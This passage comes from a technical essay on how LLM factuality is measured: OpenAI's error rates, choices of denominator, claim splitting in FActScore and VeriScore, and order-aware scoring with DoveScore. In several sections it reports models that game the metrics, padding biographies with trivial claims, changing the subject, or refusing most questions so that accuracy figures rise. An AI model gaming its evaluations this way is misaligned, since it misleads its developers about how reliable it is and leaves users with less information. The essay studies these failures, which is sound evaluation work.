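| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged by users | Answers with any error; whether the flagged error recurs |

The GPT-5.4 figures appeared in the announcement but not among the baseline safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), none of which tests factuality.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) no longer reports the claim error rate. It reports whether an answer contained any error and whether it repeated the specific error a user had flagged. The largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same two measures. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged ones, especially at settings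 where it reasons very little before answering.

The record doesn't support the suspicion that OpenAI chose whichever unit looked best. The response rate showed the larger improvement for GPT-5, while the claim rate did for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI dropped the claim rate even though it had most recently shown the larger improvement.

Neither rate shows which errors users noticed and cared enough to report. Checking whether a model repeats those errors is therefore a little closer to measuring what matters to users, but it is still far from a measure of harm. People can flag only the mistakes they recognise. A traveller who believes a wrong visa rule has no reason to complain until she reaches the airport, and even then she may not connect the problem to the model's answer. A model can also avoid repeating an error by giving a vaguer answer or making a different mistake. The share of answers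 with any error, if reported alongside, would include the different mistake but not the vaguer answer.

Flagged prompts also tend to favour a new model over an old one. Suppose two models each get 10% of prompts wrong, and half of those prompts are the same for both. If a developer tests them only on the prompts that the older model got wrong, the newer model will fail on half of them and the older one, if it repeats its errors, will fail on all of them. The newer model will seem twice as good, although the two are equally accurate. How much this affects OpenAI's comparisons depends on which models produced the flagged answers, and OpenAI says only that they came from users of its "prior models". OpenAI warns in the Astra card that error rates on these prompts should be much higher than in ordinary use, but that warning is about absolute rates, not the comparison between models.

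### Why the reports do not add up to a trend

One model appears in two reports with incompatible figures. In August 2025, gpt-5-thinking had a claim error rate of 4.5% and major errors in 4.8% of its answers. Four months later, according to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card gave the following values:

| | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
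| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine is a secondary source, but the 8.8% for GPT-5.1 matches OpenAI's announcement. If the other values are also right, GPT-5 Thinking's claim error rate fell by three quarters between the two reports, while its response error rate rose by half.

A change in the model's accuracy can't easily explain why the two rates moved in opposite directions. A claim error rate of 1.1% and a response error rate of 7.3% imply an average of at least 6.6 claims per answer, even if every error is major and no answer contains two. Some errors are surely minor, so the average must be higher. Perhaps the grader split the answers more finely, or the new prompts called for longer answers. OpenAI also notes that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models, so the model itself may have changed slightly. Comparing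 the 4.5% from August with GPT-5.2's 0.8% would suggest that the claim error rate fell by more than 80%, but the like-for-like fall, from 1.1%, is 27%. OpenAI's summary was that GPT-5.2 performed on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

The choice of prompts can matter more than the unit of analysis. OpenAI also tested the GPT-5 models on FActScore's public biography prompts and on LongFact's prompts, which ask for detailed answers about particular objects or broad concepts, but it reported only claim error rates for these tests. The older model o3 graded the answers. It listed the factual claims relevant to the prompt, then checked them on the web in batches of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure.

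OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows that, with browsing, gpt-5-thinking's claim error rate was between 0.7% and 1.0% on these sets, compared with 4.5% on ChatGPT prompts. For o3, the rate was between 4.5% and 5.7% on these sets and 12.7% on ChatGPT prompts. Without browsing, the rates on biographies rose to 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking and 24.2% for o3, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. A 1% claim error rate therefore means little without a description of the questions and the tools.

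Outsiders could repeat the test on the public sets, because anyone can obtain the prompts and OpenAI published its grading instructions. The ChatGPT conversations are private, for good reason, so outsiders have to accept both the choice of prompts and the verdicts, which makes careful documentation more important. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, a report for *Fortune*, Forlini (2026) criticised how the company handled figures that it revised after Astra's launch. OpenAI did add a dated change log to the system card, which records, for example, that a misconfigured test had produced wrong HealthBench scores. None of the logged changes concerns the factuality results, but the episode shows that a figure copied from a system card on launch day may later be out of date.

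### Questions with a single answer

On short factual questions, claim and response error rates are largely the same, but evaluators must still decide how to count questions the model declines to answer. They can calculate the error rate as a share of all questions, of the questions the model attempted, or of the questions it did not answer correctly. The ranking of models can change depending on which they use.

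OpenAI reported results on the SimpleQA questions for models working without web access. It gave the share of all questions that each model got right and the share it got wrong, which it called the hallucination rate. The other columns follow from those two:

| | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Wrong, as a share of attempts | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
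| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% | 35% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |

A score that counts only right answers ranks gpt-5-thinking-mini slightly below its predecessor, o4-mini, even though the newer model made far fewer errors. o4-mini answered almost every question and got three quarters of them wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half and got a quarter of all the questions wrong.

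The smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, answered 31% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 40% for gpt-5-thinking. But of the questions it attempted, it got 74% wrong, compared with 42% for gpt-5-thinking. The second rate is the one that matters to a user reading an answer, because the questions a model declined don't make that answer any more reliable.

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the last of these denominators for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore answered 37% of all questions wrongly (86% of the remaining 43%) and declined about 6%. This means 39% of the answers it gave were wrong, rather than 86%.

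This rate is a reasonable measure of how a model behaves when it doesn't know something, as Artificial Analysis intended. But it can rise even when users receive fewer false answers. Suppose a later model answered 70% of the questions correctly and 27% wrongly, and declined 3%. Users would receive fewer false answers than from GPT-5.5, but the hallucination rate would rise from 86% to 90%, because the model would decline a smaller share of the questions it couldn't answer.

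The newest results vary widely. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. In late October the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at its highest setting, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The share of all questions a model answers wrongly can't exceed its hallucination rate, so Argon gave false answers to at most 4% of them. A reader also needs Argon's accuracy to tell whether it answered the rest correctly or declined most of them.

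## Scoring the same text with different ways of splitting it

OpenAI's figures compare models that wrote different answers, so a change in score can come from the models or from the scoring. Several research groups have separated the two by scoring the same texts in more than one way.

### One sentence, three scores

Wanner and colleagues use an invented sentence to show why splitting matters: "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." The real Babbage, a nineteenth-century pioneer of computing, was an English mathematician and philosopher. The sentence is right about two things and wrong about two, and its score depends on how an evaluator splits it:

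| Way of splitting | Claims about Babbage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | a French mathematician (false); a philosopher and food critic (false) | 0 of 2 |
| One property per claim | a mathematician (true); a philosopher (true); French (false); a food critic (false) | 2 of 4 |
| One property per claim, plus a trivial one | the same four; a person (true) | 3 of 5 |

The score rises from 0% to 60% although the text stays the same. A rule that fails any text with a false claim gives the same verdict all three times, but only because the splitter keeps the errors. If the splitter returned only "Babbage was a mathematician", the sentence would get a perfect score at both levels.

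### Six ways to split 6,000 biographies

To measure the effect on real output, Wanner and colleagues took existing biographies of 500 people by each of 12 models and split them into claims in six ways. The first two methods used FActScore's own prompt and a reworded version of it. The third used a prompt from WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia. For the fourth, the researchers wrote a prompt with examples based on Bertrand Russell's theory that complex facts consist of simple ones, so each example claim gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things. The fifth also gave the language model a grammatical analysis of each sentence. The sixth, PredPatt, extracted claims from such an analysis by rule and used a language model only to turn the fragments into sentences.

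They also introduced DecompScore, which measures the split rather than the text. It is the average number of claims per biography that the original sentences actually make. The averages over all 12 models were:

| Way of splitting | Claims per biography | DecompScore | FActScore | FActScore without claims the sentence does not make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% | 37.2% |
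| Prompt plus grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% | 37.0% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% | 38.0% |
| Reworded FActScore prompt | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% | 37.9% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% | 27.6% |
| Russell-style prompt | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% | 35.6% |

The biographies come from systems from 2023 and earlier, such as GPT-4 and Alpaca, so the absolute scores don't show how factual current models are. The finding that identical text gets different scores when it is split differently still applies. The size of the effect depends heavily on the quality of the splitter. PredPatt produced nonsense such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and its scores were about ten points lower than those of the other methods. The remaining five methods differed by only 2.3 points on average, and by 5 points on GPT-4's biographies.

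Finer splitting does not always raise the score the way it did in the Babbage example. The WiCE and Russell-style prompts both gave 33.0%, although one produced more than twice as many claims as the other.

Finer splitting can still affect response-level scores, because every extra claim is another chance for a false alarm. If a grader flags 3% of true claims at random, a fully correct biography fails 46% of the time when split into 20 claims and 73% of the time when split into 43.

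Wanner and colleagues recommend dropping every claim that the original sentence does not make, because such claims are the splitter's mistakes and shouldn't count against the model that wrote the text. In their data, this raised the average score under every method by 2.6 to 4.2 points, but the methods still differed by 2.4 points with PredPatt excluded.

Part of the rise probably has little to do with invented claims. The filter removed only about 1% of the claims produced with the WiCE prompt, yet ChatGPT's score rose from 51.4% to 60.2%. Removing so few claims couldn't raise the score that much if all claims were pooled, but FActScore averages over answers. Some of those answers are refusals, which yield a few unsupported claims and score close to zero. If the filter removes every claim in a refusal and the refusal is then excluded from the average, the score rises. ChatGPT declined 14%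 of the requests in the original FActScore study. If those refusals scored zero, excluding them would raise the average from 51.4% to 59.8% (51.4 / 0.86), close to the observed 60.2%.

The filter also can't restore an error that the splitter has removed. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a text with a wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the splitter writes the correct date instead, the claim counts as true. The filter would delete that claim because the text doesn't make it, but the model's error would still be missing from the count. The filter would also keep "Babbage was a person", because the sentence about Babbage implies it.

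### True claims that inflate a score

Trivial claims like that one do appear in practice. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, had people examine claims that SAFE had extracted with FActScore's prompt, one of which was "3.2 is a number". From a passage about Longwood House, SAFE extracted four separate claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. The last claim implies the other three, so a grader who confirms it gives credit four times for one statement.

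Overlap can also lower a score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, discuss a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, which yields four nested claims:

- He was a pilot.
- He was the Command Module Pilot.
- He was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission.
- He was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969.

If the sentence gave the wrong year, only the last claim would be false and the score would be 75%. If it named Apollo 12 instead, the last two claims would be false and the score would be 50%. Each version contains one mistake, but a mistake lowers the score more the earlier it enters the chain of claims.

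A model can exploit these weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues trained two small models, Mistral-7B and the much older GPT-2, to write biographies that stated the obvious or repeated easy facts. They then scored the texts with FActScore, both alone and with a filter called Core:

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, stating the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
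| Mistral-7B, repeating easy facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, stating the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeating easy facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 has little information about most of these people, but it scored far higher by stating the obvious than Mistral-7B did with ordinary biographies. Repetition didn't help GPT-2 in the same way, perhaps because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

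Core works between splitting and checking. It gives each claim a weight that reflects how surprising the claim is, given only statements that hold for almost anyone, such as "this person exists" or "this person breathes". If *h* is one of these statements and *c* is the claim, the weight is

$$w(c) = \min_{h}\,\bigl(-\log P(c \mid h)\bigr)$$

A claim that follows from one of the stock statements has a probability close to 1 and a weight close to 0, so Core leaves it out when selecting the set of claims with the highest total weight. No selected claim may imply another, and a chosen share of the selected claims must follow from the original sentence.

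In another test, Jiang and colleagues took good biographies, made about half of their supported claims false, and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did when Core was used.

Core achieves this partly by undoing the split. From the four claims about Collins, it would keep only the most specific one. If the year were wrong, the score would be 0 of 1 instead of 3 of 4, so the sentence would lose the partial credit that claim-level scoring is meant to give. The filter also lowers the scores of answers that were not written to game the metric. On medical questions, the score for Mistral-7B's ordinary answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Core relies on other models to judge which claims imply which, so Jiang and colleagues do not expect it to stop every attempt to game the score.

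### Fragments, opinions and missing context

Other splitting errors make a text look less accurate than it is. FActScore and SAFE extract every statement, including those that no source could confirm. Song and colleagues give as examples "I am 1000% better", "My grandpa assembled a TV" and a comparison of the plant pigment betacyanin to a superhero cape. A grader finds no evidence for these statements and marks them as unsupported, although the model has made no factual error.

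VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, so it leaves out advice, fiction and opinion. Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a description of a single event or state, with whatever details, such as time and place, are needed to identify it. The method found 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in model-written stories, compared with 2.08 in biographies. Three annotators chose VeriScore's claim lists over SAFE's 93% of the time, but the design of the comparison somewhat favoured VeriScore. The annotators had to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to extract. To save time and money, the researchers also left out SAFE's final step, a relevance check that might have removed some of the bad claims.

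The relevance check uses a language model to decide whether each claim is worth checking, but Song and colleagues found that it also discarded verifiable claims. Amatya and colleagues measured a similar effect when they added their own relevance filter to VeriScore and had two people review a sample of its decisions. Where the two reviewers agreed with each other, they also agreed with the filter on 99% of the claims it kept, but on only 55% of those it removed. Such filters therefore remove many relevant claims along with the padding.

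Removing opinions still leaves many claims that nobody can settle. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims extracted by VeriScore's method against web search results:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Neither | 135 | 42% |

VeriScore counts both contradicted and unresolved claims as "unsupported". Together they make up 45% of the claims, although the evidence contradicted fewer than 3%. Some of the unresolved claims were too vague to verify. For example, one described a systematic review on nicotine published in a certain journal in 2019 without identifying it.

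Pronouns cause similar problems. From a biography of Lanny Flaherty, FActScore extracted the claim "His notable film credits include The Game." A grader that searches for this sentence may find no evidence, which lowers the score, or may accept evidence about another actor in the film, which could wrongly raise it. VeriScore avoids most such cases by showing the extracting model up to three sentences before the target sentence and one after it.

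However, adding context to a claim means that one wrong detail can make the whole claim fail. VeriScore treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim and accepts it only if the evidence supports every part. If the year were wrong, the statement would score 0 of 1. Splitting it into separate claims about the founder, the year and the place would give 2 of 3 and show which part was wrong, but each claim would have to repeat the names to be intelligible.

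Some statements cannot be split. Song and colleagues cite the assertion that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. This assertion links an event to a later norm, and no shorter piece of the sentence contains that link.

### When splitting helps the grader

Experiments give mixed support for the idea that short claims are easier to check than long ones, which is one reason evaluators split answers. *MiniCheck* (2024) checked statements against a document, both whole and split into two to four claims each. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance, had mixed effects on specialised checking models, and cost two to four times as much. In *QuanTemp* (2024), which tested statements containing numbers, splitting raised a standard accuracy measure by 31.6%. Many of these statements compare quantities, and a checker has to look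 up each quantity before it can compare them. Some verdicts were still wrong because the splitter had divided a statement too finely or not at all.

Evidence retrieval may explain part of the disagreement. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a statement into claims improved results only when each claim had evidence selected for it. When all the claims shared evidence chosen for the whole statement, splitting did not help and sometimes made the verdicts worse. A document that is enough to judge the whole statement may contain little information about one part of it.

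The form of the split matters too. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tested a fixed template with slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. It split short statements into fragments too vague to check, because most short statements don't fill all six slots. Splitting each statement into as many claims as it contained avoided this problem.

Leaving claims unsplit can lower a score with a strict grader and raise it with a lenient one. In the Babbage example, a strict grader rejects "a philosopher and food critic" because half of it is false. Real graders are often more lenient. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model tended to accept unsplit statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of the parts.

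The best claim size may differ between graders. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that some graders performed best on claims of a different size from those that standard prompts produce, and trained a splitter to suit the grader. Tailoring the splitter in this way could make verdicts more accurate, but evaluators with different graders would then be counting different units, so their percentages would be harder to compare.

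### Judging the split itself

People and language models sometimes disagree on how many claims a sentence contains, and people presumably disagree with each other too. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences. When they differed, ChatGPT usually produced more.

DecompScore prefers whichever split yields the most claims that the sentence supports, but Huang points out that a splitter could raise it by paraphrasing the same claim over and over. DecMetrics replaces it with three measures. Completeness is the probability that the claims, taken together, imply the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the text implies. The third measure, semantic entropy, rewards variety. It groups claims that imply one another and computes

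$$-\sum_{C} P(C)\log P(C)$$

where *P(C)* is the share of claims in group *C*. Returning a sentence unsplit would give full marks for completeness and correctness but an entropy of 0. Four unrelated claims give an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39.

For Babbage, these measures score the four single-property claims above the two coarse ones, whose entropy is about 0.69. Adding the trivial fifth claim, "a person", can remove most or all of the entropy. "A mathematician", "a philosopher" and "a food critic" each imply "a person", so all these claims fall into one group if groups merge whenever they share a member. This penalises padding, but far too heavily for one harmless extra claim.

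Huang trained a model to compute the three measures. It was 99% accurate on test examples that Huang generated the same way as the training data. On two established tests of whether one sentence implies another, it scored 83% and 72%, while most of the existing models in the comparison scored over 90%, so its verdicts on other kinds of text may be less reliable. *CREDENCE* (2026) directly compared an automatic measure of split quality, based on meaning, with human judgement. The measure matched the majority's choice between two splits in 45 of 82 pairs, which is not much better than chance.

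A splitter's outright mistakes may matter little in an ordinary evaluation. In *VetScore* (2026), which scores long answers to veterinary questions, the researchers read 120 randomly chosen splits and found problems in 11. After they corrected these by hand and reran the rest of the pipeline, the scores for the affected passages changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. This is good evidence that a competent splitter's mistakes are tolerable, but it doesn't show how a different but equally valid level of detail would affect the scores, since the researchers corrected only the splits they considered faulty.

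### Training gains under a common metric

Evaluators' choices matter more when researchers use the scores to show that a training method works. Amatya and colleagues examined five published methods for making models more factual, each from a paper with its own base model, test questions and metric. They trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each method and scored the long answers with VeriScore.

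Almost none of the published gains remained. On biographies, the untrained model had a factual precision of 35.1%, and four of the trained models scored between 28.1% and 34.3%. The fifth, trained with a method called FAITH, reached 37.4%, but its answers were a word or a single short sentence and averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model. The only other significant improvement came from a method called FactGRPO, which gained 0.017 in a combined score after the relevance filter.

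The methods may still be useful despite these results, because Amatya and colleagues trained each model once, often for less time than the original papers describe. They gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its published training.

The same study also re-scored fixed sets of answers under different rules, and the effects were often larger than any effect of training:

| Answers | Rule changed | Score under one rule | Score under the other |
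|---|---|---|---|
| FAITH, general questions | Answers without claims count as zero, or are left out | 10.1% | 78.1% |
| Untrained model, biographies | Evidence from web search, or from Wikipedia | 35.1% | 14.0% |
| Untrained model, general questions | All supported claims count, or only relevant ones | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| Untrained model, biographies | Full credit for length at 5 supported claims, or at 29 | 0.442 | 0.331 |

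The last row concerns F1@*K*, which VeriScore uses to combine precision with length. If an answer has *S* supported claims and precision *P*,

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

*K* is the number of supported claims that earns full credit for length. Evaluators usually set it to the median number of claims per answer across the models they are comparing. Adding a wordier model to the comparison can therefore change the other models' scores. An answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.86 if *K* is 15 and 0.60 if *K* is 30. VeriScore is still used as a main metric, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs it with GPT-5.

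The way an answer is split into claims varies even when every rule is fixed. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, fewer than half yielded the same list of claims both times.

Models trained with some of the methods had learned to exploit the count. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with FactGRPO said it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. The claims were true, and the reply scored 0.93 for factuality and 0 for relevance. Relevance contributed at most 0.1 to the total reward, so the model lost little reward by changing the subject.

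Another method, KnowRL, shows the same problem on short questions. On 500 SimpleQA questions, accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% with the released model, in line with the published gain. But the metric excludes refusals, which rose from 10% to 93% of the questions, while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

Two of the researchers also labelled 300 of the extracted claims by hand, and both judged that 24 were not claims. Where they agreed on whether web evidence supported a claim, they confirmed VeriScore's verdict on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. VeriScore's precision is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, even though VeriScore rewards padding.

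### The same answers by claim and by answer

Few studies score the same answers both claim by claim and as a whole. *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) does so while testing how systems handle false information in retrieved text and images. Its benchmark, QIMG-7, has 110 questions, each with 16 combinations of genuine and falsified evidence. The systems could answer from memory, from the text, or from the text and images together, and the more sophisticated ones tried to choose the most trustworthy answer.

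A grading model gave each whole answer a score of 1 if trusted evidence supported it, 0.5 if the evidence supported it partly, 0.25 if the case was uncertain and 0 otherwise. For 25 of the questions, the researchers also split the answers into claims and scored each one, with uncertain claims counting as 0. The figures below are averages over genuine and falsified text:

| System | By answer, 110 questions | By claim, 25 questions |
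|---|---|---|
| Field-Selector, picks one of the three answers | 0.816 | 0.828 |
| Soft-Conductor, can also combine them | 0.804 | 0.833 |
| Cascaded Router, judges the evidence but not the answers | 0.794 | 0.822 |
| Memory only | 0.766 | 0.793 |
| Text and images together | 0.699 | 0.699 |

The top two systems swap places and the other three keep theirs, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. The swap is weak evidence that the unit matters, because the two systems differ by only 0.005 when scored by claim and the two columns cover different numbers of questions.

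The close agreement is also less reassuring than it looks because this answer-level score gives partial credit, so an answer that is half right gets about 0.5 with either method. A response-level rule that failed any answer containing an error could produce a different order.

Eletter and colleagues warn that scoring whole answers can hide a small error in a mostly plausible text, and one of their cases shows this. For a question about William Post, a doctored image claimed he had invented the microwave oven. Field-Selector rejected the image and answered from memory that Post was a lottery winner, but gave a wrong birth date. The grader still awarded full marks. A claim-level check would at least have given the grader the date as a separate item.

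### Whether a fixed method can still rank models

Defenders of claim-level scoring can accept most of these findings and reply that the ranking of models matters, not their absolute scores. If an evaluator splits and checks every model's answers in the same way, the distortions should affect all models alike and leave their ranking unchanged.

Wanner and colleagues' data largely support this reply. Three of the other five methods ranked the 12 models in the same order as FActScore's own prompt. The remaining two, the WiCE prompt and PredPatt, produced orders with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.97 with FActScore's. Even a splitter that produced nonsense kept most of the order, though it lowered the average by 11 points.

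Those models were easy to rank, though, since their FActScores ranged from 13.5% to 55.9%. Models with closer scores changed places. With FActScore's prompt, Alpaca 65B led InstructGPT by 3.3 points, but with the WiCE prompt it trailed by 0.4. PredPatt moved GPT-4 from first place to third. Developers often care about gaps of about this size when they compare a new model with its predecessor, or one training method with another.

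The reply also holds only if the models write in similar ways and nobody has trained them to score well on the metric. Jiang and colleagues' version of GPT-2 did not meet these conditions, and it outscored an ordinary Mistral-7B by 28 points while giving almost no information. Less deliberate padding can have a similar effect if only one of the models does it.

Scoring every model with the same method does not show that the resulting ranking is correct. With web search as evidence, the models that Amatya and colleagues trained with FLAME and FactGRPO had lower precision on biographies than the untrained model. With Wikipedia as evidence, both had higher precision, and the difference was significant for FactGRPO. Each method was applied consistently across models, but the two led to opposite conclusions about whether the training had helped. When one model leads narrowly, an evaluator can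 re-score the same answers with a second splitter and a second source of evidence to check whether it still leads.

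## True statements that mislead as a whole

A text made entirely of true claims can still mislead through the order of the claims, the causes it implies, the points it emphasises, the scope it gives to a finding, or the person it appears to describe. A second splitter or a second source of evidence can expose mistakes in how an evaluator checked the claims, but not these errors in how the claims combine.

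### How true claims mislead

*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) defines misleading content as factually correct content that implies something false or unsupported, including anything readers would typically infer from it. Research on half-truths is usually narrower. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) describes half-truths as factually correct claims that mislead because they omit critical context. *Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) also describes the omission as intentional. Its example is a statement that electronic gadgets are mandatory for a census, which leaves out that the government will provide them.

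The narrower definitions don't suit an evaluation of language models very well, because a text can mislead readers without anyone intending it to and without leaving anything out. Half-truth datasets can also include plain errors. Many of their examples come from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, whose "half true" label covers statements that are only partially accurate, according to the definitions in *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025). A system's score on these datasets therefore doesn't show how many errors would be missed by checking individual claims.

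Some invented examples:

| What misleads | Text | What a reader would conclude | What is actually the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The firm recalled the heater. Two houses burned down. | The recall failed to prevent the fires. | The fires led to the recall. |
| Implied cause | The town installed speed cameras in May, and accidents had halved by August. | The cameras prevented accidents. | Roadworks closed the busiest road in June. |
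| Emphasis | A drug review with nine sentences on headache relief and half a sentence on strokes | The risk of a stroke is a side issue. | Most doctors avoid the drug because of the strokes. |
| Scope | The diet lowers blood pressure. | It works for people in general. | The only study followed 40 men over 60 for twelve weeks. |
| Who | Anna Berg swam at the 1988 Olympics. Anna Berg became a judge in 2003. | One woman did both. | Two women have the same name. |

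FActScore averages separate verdicts, so the order of the claims doesn't affect the score. If the splitter returns the same claims for a true story and a reordered version, both get the same score, however good the grader is. In the scope example, by contrast, the problem is in the wording of a single claim. A strict grader could reject that claim, but a lenient one could accept it because the diet did lower blood pressure in the men studied.

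Splitting a text into separate facts can also delete the words that connect them. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a sentence stating that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, so a score based on them alone would be perfect. A more careful splitter could keep "because" and produce a third claim, that the second fact causes the first. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy, 2025) notes that claims are often rejected for getting cause and effect wrong, but that automated fact-checkers had no dedicated way of reasoning about cause and effect.

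Keeping the connecting words doesn't help when the connection is only implied. Chan and colleagues discuss a statement that John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to leave her. Most readers will assume that the fight came first, and often that it contributed to the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the statement is literally true but misleading. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, likewise concludes that decomposition can preserve the truth of a text without preserving what it implies. The survey adds that this matters less when a claim is arithmetic, as with many financial figures.

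### Reordering a true story

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduced the most direct test of this weakness, a benchmark called MontageLie that measures faithfulness to a source text. In the paper's opening example, Mike hit Amy, they broke up, and Amy went to the movies with John. A version that begins with the trip to the movies suggests that the trip provoked Mike to hit Amy, although all three events took place.

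The benchmark has 1,303 items, about half based on television transcripts and half on literary texts. Each item starts with a source text, on average about 4,200 words long, and a correct summary of about 260 words. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, split the summary into a chronological list of events. The researchers shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new text from it one event at a time, treating each event as the next thing that happened. They controlled the difficulty through the share of pairs of events that ended up in the wrong order. For *n* events,

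$$\text{ShuffleD} = \frac{\text{pairs of events in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

In the reordered story about Amy, two of the three pairs are wrong, so the value is 2/3. Each summary has four false versions, ranging from "easy", with 80% to 90% of pairs reversed, to "extreme", with 5% to 15% reversed.

A checker could do well just by comparing the order of sentences in the two texts, but that would penalise a truthful story told in flashback. The researchers therefore also had the model retell every text, true or false, with a different narrative technique while keeping its meaning. People checked 200 false versions and found that nearly all contained the same events as the original summary but had a different meaning.

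The measure is AUC-ROC, the probability that a checker scores a randomly chosen correct text higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore, checks sentence by sentence | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
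| GPT-4o-mini, reads the whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than chance, even on the easy versions. ROUGE, which only counts shared words and phrases, reached about 54. The most informative comparison is between FActScore and GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text, because both used the same model. The model could partly detect the false stories when it read the whole text, but not when it judged one claim at a time. AlignScore was the best of three sentence-level methods. Zheng and colleagues think these methods beat FActScore because a sentence is a larger unit than a claim.

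Reading the whole text still didn't work well. At 64.23, GPT-4o-mini would give the false text the higher score in more than a third of comparisons. A whole-text score also doesn't show where the problem is.

### Adding order to the score

DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues propose as a remedy, keeps the separate claims but adds a check of their order. It first divides the claims into events and descriptions, such as "Amy is a beautiful girl", whose position in the story doesn't matter. A grader checks each claim against the source. The method then sorts the correct events twice, once by when they happened according to the source and once by when they happened according to the text under test. The order score is 1 minus ShuffleD for the two lists. The final score is

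$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

where *S* with subscript *E* is the share of events that are correct, *S* with subscript *EO* is the order score, *S* with subscript *D* is the share of descriptions that are correct, and *α* is the share of claims that are events. The reordered story about Amy, with the description added, has three events and one description, all correct. Its order score is 1/3, so its DoveScore is ¾ × 1 × ⅓ + ¼ × 1 = 0.5. Its FActScore would be 1.

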